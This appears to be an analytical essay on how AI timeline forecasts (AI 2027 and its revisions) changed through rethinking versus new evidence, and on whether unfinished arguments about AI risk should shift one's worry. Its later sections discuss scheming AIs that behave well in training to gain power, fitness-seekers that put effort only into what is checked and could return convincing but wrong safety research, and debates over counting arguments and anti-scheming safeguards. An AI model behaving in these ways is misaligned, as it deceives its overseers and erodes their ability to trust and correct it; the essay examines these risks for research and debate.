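The clearest record of rethinking comes from a forecast of when AI will be able to take over programming. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which described in detail how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent within about three years. They also published a model of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended a trend in time horizons measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

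In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* disputes most of it but accepts several points. Fixing the errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the model's median for the superhuman coder (the date by which it gives a 50% probability of one existing) from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One programming error accounted for nine months of the delay.

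Correcting errors moved the model's median by more than two years, with no change needed in the facts about AI. Its creators could have found the errors by rereading their own work, but outsiders found most of them, and the Project paid the two critics $500 each. The correction therefore relied on testimony, not on reflection alone.

Further thought also gave reason to predict an earlier date. The original model gave a 45% weight to the possibility that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. Lifland, who set many of the model's parameters, later decided that the weight should have been higher. His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

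The Project then rebuilt the model. With every parameter at its median value, the time-horizon version of the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the five years like this:

| Change to the model | Delay | Rethinking or new evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years | Rethinking: the old model overlooked diminishing returns, contained a bug and assumed a more optimistic path |
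| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | about 1 year | Rethinking |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year | Unclear, since these are revised projections |
| Other parameters have new values | about 1 year | 0.6 years from slower measured progress, the rest unclear |

By this count, about three of the five years came from better modelling and 0.6 from new data, and the rest is hard to assign. The Project also concludes that better modelling changed its forecasts more than new evidence did. But the total depends on the comparison. If the old model assumes ordinary exponential growth, it predicts September 2028, and the delay is 3.25 years.

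One assumption could still change the forecast more than everything in the table. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the new model has 33 parameters, and that the one setting whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that switching to ordinary exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, delayed his forecast date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. Until the data show which curve is right, a forecaster can move the date by years just by reconsidering its shape.

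### People's forecasts moved less than the model's

Several newspaper articles made the change look bigger than it was by comparing 2027, the most likely single year in the original forecast, with a median from the new model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives its forecasters' own medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

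Lifland had allowed for mistakes nobody had found yet. In 2025 he predicted a superhuman coder in 2030, although the model gave December 2028, partly because he suspected the model was missing something. By December 2025 he thought his later date looked better, and he similarly adjusted the new model's date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. This resembles the fixed correction in Hanson's model of people who know they make errors, although Lifland had only one earlier attempt to learn from.

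Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected his next update to go in that direction. But he left his median unchanged and widened his distribution in both directions.

Expecting a median date to change is not necessarily inconsistent, because conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities and not to medians. Suppose someone is 60% sure that automated coding will arrive in 2030 and 40% sure that it will arrive in 2050, and is about to learn which. Their median is 2030 now and will then be either 2030 or 2050, with a weighted average of 2038. They should expect their median to become eight years later on average, even though they should expect no average change in any of their probabilities. To tell whether Kokotajlo was inconsistent, we would need to know how he expected his probability for a particular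 date to change.

### New evidence in 2026

Kokotajlo's next update did go the way he expected. In April 2026 his median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By then they defined the milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mostly to new data, including strong results from newly tested models and a revised version of METR's measurements. Only one listed cause looks like rethinking, which is that the forecasters re-examined the existing data points and decided that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought.

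In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their model substantially, but their forecasts moved very little. They added two ways of predicting when coding will be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave Kokotajlo dates similar to those from the existing method, which made him somewhat more confident. Although the forecasters tried not to look at the results first, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that they may have unconsciously chosen parameter values that confirmed what they already believed. If so, the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

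Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's model settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now everyone in the group expects it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

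This evidence bears on the largest correction of 2025. The rebuilt model had lengthened timelines mainly by lowering its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it fully automates programming, but METR found a much larger effect than the model predicted. The forecasters had been right to fix the bug and to include diminishing returns. But removing one error from a model can make its predictions worse if that error had been offsetting another. Lifland and colleagues had several hypotheses about what went wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

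### Revisions in both directions

Other forecasters have also cited rethinking, though usually together with new evidence. In the closest case here to pure reflection, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update gave early 2031 as a median for the full automation of AI research. The reader then said that timelines should be slightly longer, mostly because of "thinking more carefully", and added that their views were not very stable on reflection.

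Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports a larger move toward shorter timelines. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He changed his estimate mainly because of new evidence, as two rounds of models had beaten his expectations and he had watched AI complete software projects that would take people months. But he had also given too little weight to the combined effect of two advantages AI has when software is easy to check. Companies can train AI on such software more effectively, and the AI can keep testing and repairing its own work. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. He could have noticed the argument earlier, but he needed the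 results to see how much it mattered.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli moved the other way after METR's November report. He first published an explanation of the report that largely supported its findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says that reflection and new evidence both made him less comfortable with that position, and his points divide fairly well into those two categories.

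One change came from working out the implications of his first article, which had supposed that AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast. He later calculated that a company in that position would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which he found unbelievable. He also reasoned that a company will give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive, so some of the faster progress must come from that. And he noticed that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in every other field.

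Tadepalli also cites outside evidence. In a survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. By his calculation, this implies that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. He also counts Google DeepMind's recent return to the front as evidence that a lead in using AI for research matters less than he had thought. The survey and his reflection support each other, because he knew from his calculation about losing researchers what to look for in the answers.

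Correcting a model can also shorten timelines. According to the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson used estimates of some key quantities that were far off, and fixing them moved the model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

### Which revisions people publish

We can't tell from these cases how often rethinking raises or lowers estimates, because people are more likely to publish a revision when it is large or surprising, and rarely publish when their estimate stays the same. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by planning regular updates. Otherwise, it might never have published its August report of almost no change.

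The cases are not independent either. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) collects revisions that many people made after METR's report, along with sceptics' views. If ten people change their timelines after reading the same report and each other's reactions, they provide much less evidence about how people reason than ten who change theirs separately.

Forecasters' own explanations may also be unreliable. Lifland's median estimate for when AI would match top experts fell from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 in mid-2024. He has since forgotten exactly why he made either change. He thinks faster progress than he expected probably explains much of the first, and that the second came at least partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. To learn how thinking affects their estimates, forecasters would have to write down the reason for each change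 when they make it.

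## Do unfinished arguments about AI risk justify expecting to become more or less worried?

Unfinished arguments can make it likely that a person will become more worried about AI, or less, but they don't justify keeping an estimate that she expects to change on average. If she has good reason to think the missing steps will raise or lower her estimate on average, it should already reflect that.

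### Missed dangers and failed safeguards

People might expect to become more worried because researchers keep finding ways for things to go wrong that earlier work overlooked. For several years, much of the discussion was about schemers, which Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines as AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power for themselves or other AIs later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a danger that people looking only for schemers would miss. A fitness-seeker is an AI that mainly aims to do well in training and tests. It may not want to run the world, but it puts effort only into what somebody might check. Safety research is hard to check, so a company that gave this work to a fitness-seeker might get results that look excellent but are wrong.

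Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers more likely than classic schemers, but easier to defend against. They can still become dangerous, for example if an outsider offers them a small bribe, or if one copy of the AI takes up an ambitious goal and spreads it to other copies through shared memory.

Proposed safeguards can also look worse on closer inspection. One idea for preventing scheming is to tempt an AI to pursue long-term goals early in training, before it understands its situation, and penalise it whenever it pursues them. *Scheming AIs* lists several obstacles. The trainers may not think of every goal that could cause trouble, and they may not know when the AI starts to understand that it is in training. A model that has learned from huge amounts of text may be close to understanding this from the start. Dangerous goals could also appear later, when the AI reflects on what it wants.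 Anyone who was counting on this safeguard would probably be more worried after working through the list.

### Weak steps in long arguments

On the other side, a long argument for catastrophe may contain a weak step that nobody has noticed. A schemer is supposed to behave well in training so that training won't change its goals. *Scheming AIs* questions this step by imagining someone who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them better at stacking. By the end, they may care more about bricks than about the charity. Training might change an AI's goals in the same way even if the AI behaved well, which would make scheming a poor way to protect them.

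Carlsmith admits that it is hard to keep track of all the smaller conditions that scheming requires. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that the scenario is very improbable, and that estimates of existential risk should fall accordingly because so many stories of catastrophe depend on it. Weak steps are even harder to find when nobody has written the argument out step by step. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, neither set out their premises clearly nor offer a testable theory.

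The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the Risks". He goes through well-known estimates of existential risk, beginning with climate change, and argues that they fall under close examination. He once put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called that figure too generous. Someone who holds an estimate this low should, by the limit on large rises, see at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 0.2%, so they must be almost certain that nobody will show them a serious danger they have missed.

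Plans for making AI safe also rely on long arguments that can contain hidden flaws, so the researcher can't predict which way her estimate will move just from knowing that long arguments often fail. If her p(doom) is low because she trusts a particular safeguard, finding a flaw in it will raise her estimate, whereas a flaw in the reasoning about how AIs will behave will lower an estimate that is high because of that reasoning.

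### Counting the goals an AI might have

The dispute over the counting argument for scheming shows how hard it can be to predict whether scrutiny will strengthen or weaken an argument. According to the counting argument, many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, because power is useful for almost anything, while an AI that does well in training without scheming needs a much more specific goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, training will probably produce one.

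Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals, understands its situation and was trained with the methods of 2023. He called this number a gut estimate, and said that most of the case for expecting schemers rests on some form of counting argument.

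Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A neural network that learns from examples could treat new cases in countless ways, nearly all of them wrong, so by the same reasoning networks should almost always memorise their examples and fail on anything new. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The number of ways to assign an answer to every sum has about 430 million digits. Trained networks do learn to add, even though almost none of the assignments that fit the 992 examples get even half of the other sums right.

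Bad networks are possible, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training still found a network close to these that got 98.5% of new cases right. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

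The researcher Alex Turner agrees that counting arguments provide practically no evidence, but he doesn't see this as a reason to think making AI safe will be easy. A commenter on his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* also thought that the training methods of the time probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%. People who reject the argument can therefore still give estimates that differ by a factor of 50.

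Defenders of counting have two main replies. The first is that before anyone had seen large networks work, it was reasonable to fear that they would only memorise. On this view, the fear was wrong because of facts about how training works, and ruling out scheming takes similar facts. The second is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. In comments on their essay, Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes argue for counting the possible settings of a network's internal numbers. Many more settings produce a simple pattern than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. Byrnes thinks it still favours bad goals, because "pursue some goal or other" takes less to specify than "be helpful", but he grants that scheming takes extra thinking, which training may discourage.

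Another commenter on the essay thinks training can correct a goal more easily than these counts suggest. The commenter cites a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The program learned to go right and ignore the coin, but moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to fix this. Byrnes answers that the program was far too simple to scheme.

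The number of schemer-like goals may matter little, even if it is huge, if training works against schemers. Carlsmith considers a case with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each training step eliminated half of the remaining schemer-like goals, 100 steps would make the numbers equal, and a training run can have many millions of steps.

By 2026, researchers were relying less on the argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares it to an old puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the line. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how one describes the possible goals. According to the paper, counting still provides some evidence, but that evidence is weaker when the description is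 further from how AI companies train their systems.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat the counting argument as one consideration among several. They mainly ask whether a motive leads to behaviour that training rewards. They also consider how simple the motive is, how much extra thinking it requires, and whether the developers have made the motive they want especially prominent. After AI agents caused several incidents, Mallen wrote in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that the counting argument had received too much attention, since the case for expecting a takeover by superintelligent AI never depended on it. He now worries more about what happens when developers train AIs very hard to achieve measurable results. A commenter defended the counting argument, saying that AIs already reason about how people will grade them.

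Experiments haven't settled the question either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how theoretical arguments have led researchers to test existing models for scheming. But *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that researchers in earlier experiments told the model that its goals conflicted with its task, which makes it hard to tell whether ordinary training would produce a schemer.

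Someone who followed this dispute could reasonably have become less worried about scheming in 2024 and more worried about fitness-seeking in 2026. A flaw in one argument removes only the support it gave, and people who examine the argument may discover other dangers.

### Obstacles and shortcuts

Timelines can also change in either direction, because developers may meet an unforeseen obstacle or find a shortcut. Expected obstacles can also disappear. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people calculated that at this rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, and concluded that progress would soon stall unless human-level AI arrived first. But the doubling time was probably nearer six to ten months, so the spending limit was much further away than they thought.

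The kind of surprise a forecast leaves out depends on how the forecaster made it. If she listed the problems that developers still have to solve, her date is probably too early, because the list omits problems nobody has met yet. If she considered only today's methods, her date is probably too late, because developers may find faster ones. If she extended a trend, it already reflects past obstacles and shortcuts, so adding ten years for unknown obstacles would count them twice unless she expects more of them than before.

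Obstacles can delay AI by more than shortcuts can bring it forward. If a forecaster expects some form of AI in three years, a shortcut can bring it forward by at most three years, while an obstacle could delay it by thirty. A forecast that includes some probability of very late dates already accounts for this difference, so it is no reason to expect the probability of arrival by a given year to fall on average.

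### A check that will probably find nothing

Suppose the researcher has an argument for catastrophe that she hasn't finished checking. Her credence that it is sound is 0.4. Her p(doom) before 2100 would be 0.5 if the argument is sound and 0.05 if it isn't, so overall it is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

She plans to spend a day looking for a flaw. She has a 50% chance of finding one if it exists, and she won't mistake a sound argument for a flawed one. The argument will therefore pass her check with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it passes, her credence that it is sound should rise to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, which raises her p(doom) to about 0.307. If she finds a flaw, her p(doom) falls to 0.05.

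0.7 × 0.307 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.23

She should be 70% confident that she will be more worried tomorrow, but the expected change in her estimate is zero. Further checks of the same kind could raise her estimate again, provided each has an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw if one exists.

| Checks that found no flaw | Chance of getting this far | p(doom) at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 23% |
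| 1 | 70% | 31% |
| 2 | 55% | 38% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 43% |
| Enough to be certain | 40% | 50% |

Whether she is likely to become more or less worried depends on how thorough she plans to be. After one day she will probably be more worried, but if she keeps going until she is certain, there is a 60% chance that she will end up less worried, at 5%. Two people with the same credences could therefore make opposite predictions about their own worry and both be right, if one plans a quick check and the other a complete one.

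An unfinished argument for safety has the opposite effect. If she were instead checking a safeguard, and her p(doom) would be 0.05 if it works and 0.5 if it doesn't, a quick check would probably leave her less worried, but her expected shift would again be zero.

### What to do about a foreseen shift

If the researcher expects her estimate to change on average, she can start by asking whether she would bet at her present estimate, and whether she would bet at the one she expects to reach.

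If she would bet at both, her present number leaves out something she already knows. Suppose she remembers that checks like this one have found flaws in 40% of similar arguments, not the 30% her figures imply. Since each check catches only half of the flawed arguments, about 80% of them must be flawed. Her credence that this argument is sound should then be 0.2, and her p(doom) 14%. She has to correct the credence itself. If she only used the new odds to average her two possible later figures, 30.7% and 5%, she would get 20.4%, which is too high because the 30.7% still depends on the old credence of 0.4.

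If she would bet at her present estimate but not at the one she expects to hold in a month, she doesn't trust the thinking she has planned. Perhaps she intends to spend the month writing detailed stories about catastrophes, and knows that this will make catastrophes seem more likely. She should keep her present estimate and plan a more balanced month of thinking.

If a forecaster wouldn't bet at her current estimate of AI risk, that estimate is only provisional, like the credences Staffel describes in unfinished reasoning. She can record it, but she should act on her best prediction of the estimate she will end up with, including any allowance for possibilities she hasn't thought of yet.

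### Which arguments people write down

The researcher's notes contain mostly arguments that somebody wrote down, and people who find an argument convincing are probably more likely to write about it. Suppose 100 people consider a new argument for catastrophe and 20 are convinced. If half of the convinced people write about it but only 5% of the others do, a reader will find ten essays in favour and four against, even though 80 of the 100 people rejected the argument.

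Academic journals may also filter out criticism. Thorstad has written papers criticising effective altruism, a movement that has done much to promote concern about existential risk. He reports that when leading journals reject these papers, the most common reason is that referees or editors think the positions he criticises are too poor to deserve comment. A reader who finds few objections in the journals might therefore conclude that the arguments are strong, when the referees thought they were weak.

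Institutions also decide which arguments get careful work. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that employed Carlsmith, recruited reviewers for his 2021 report on AI risk. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, told them he planned to share their answers with Carlsmith to improve the next version. This is good practice, but a funded argument can gain answers to its critics this way, while an equally good argument from someone working alone may keep its obvious gaps. Open Philanthropy's website also hosts Wheaton's case that deceptive AI is very unlikely, so the funder did not support only one side.

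Some dangers also remain on people's lists because they are hard to study. Suppose people assign a 10% probability to each of ten newly proposed dangers. If thorough study could settle every case, they should expect to stop worrying about nine of them. Dangers that nobody can study properly will stay near 10%. Years later, the dangers that people still discuss will include many of these, and the fact that people still discuss them will be weak evidence of what a proper study would have found.

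The researcher can allow for such filters when she reads, as a buyer does with a salesman who mentions only good signs. This is harder when she thinks alone, because the ideas that come to mind most easily may be the ones she has read most often. If she can't tell how strongly her reading favoured one side, she knows that her estimate may be biased but not by how much.

### Declining to give a precise number

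Some people conclude that nobody should hold a precise p(doom). In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author suggests that superintelligent AI may call for Knightian uncertainty, in which a person cannot put exact odds on an outcome. A commenter replies with an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The bet would be settled in a separate world where the winner could collect. The commenter argues that it would be absurd to refuse, and that anyone who accepts has revealed a probability.

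Accepting the bet reveals very little, however, because it is a good deal for anyone whose p(doom) is below 99.999999999%. The post's writer admits to having some probabilities in this sense, but would refuse many bets at close to even odds and accept more as the odds became more extreme. Someone like this has a range of credences, and each bet they accept or refuse only narrows down where the range might lie.

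A range still limits which shifts a person can reasonably expect. Suppose the researcher will say only that her credence in the argument's soundness is between 0.2 and 0.6, so her p(doom) is between 14% and 32%. If the argument passes a day's check, the range becomes 20% to 39%, and if it fails, both ends drop to 5%. The argument has a 60% chance of passing at the lower end of her range and an 80% chance at the upper end, so the expected shift at each end is zero. If she expected both ends to rise on average, she would have to explain why, as would someone who expected a single estimate to rise.
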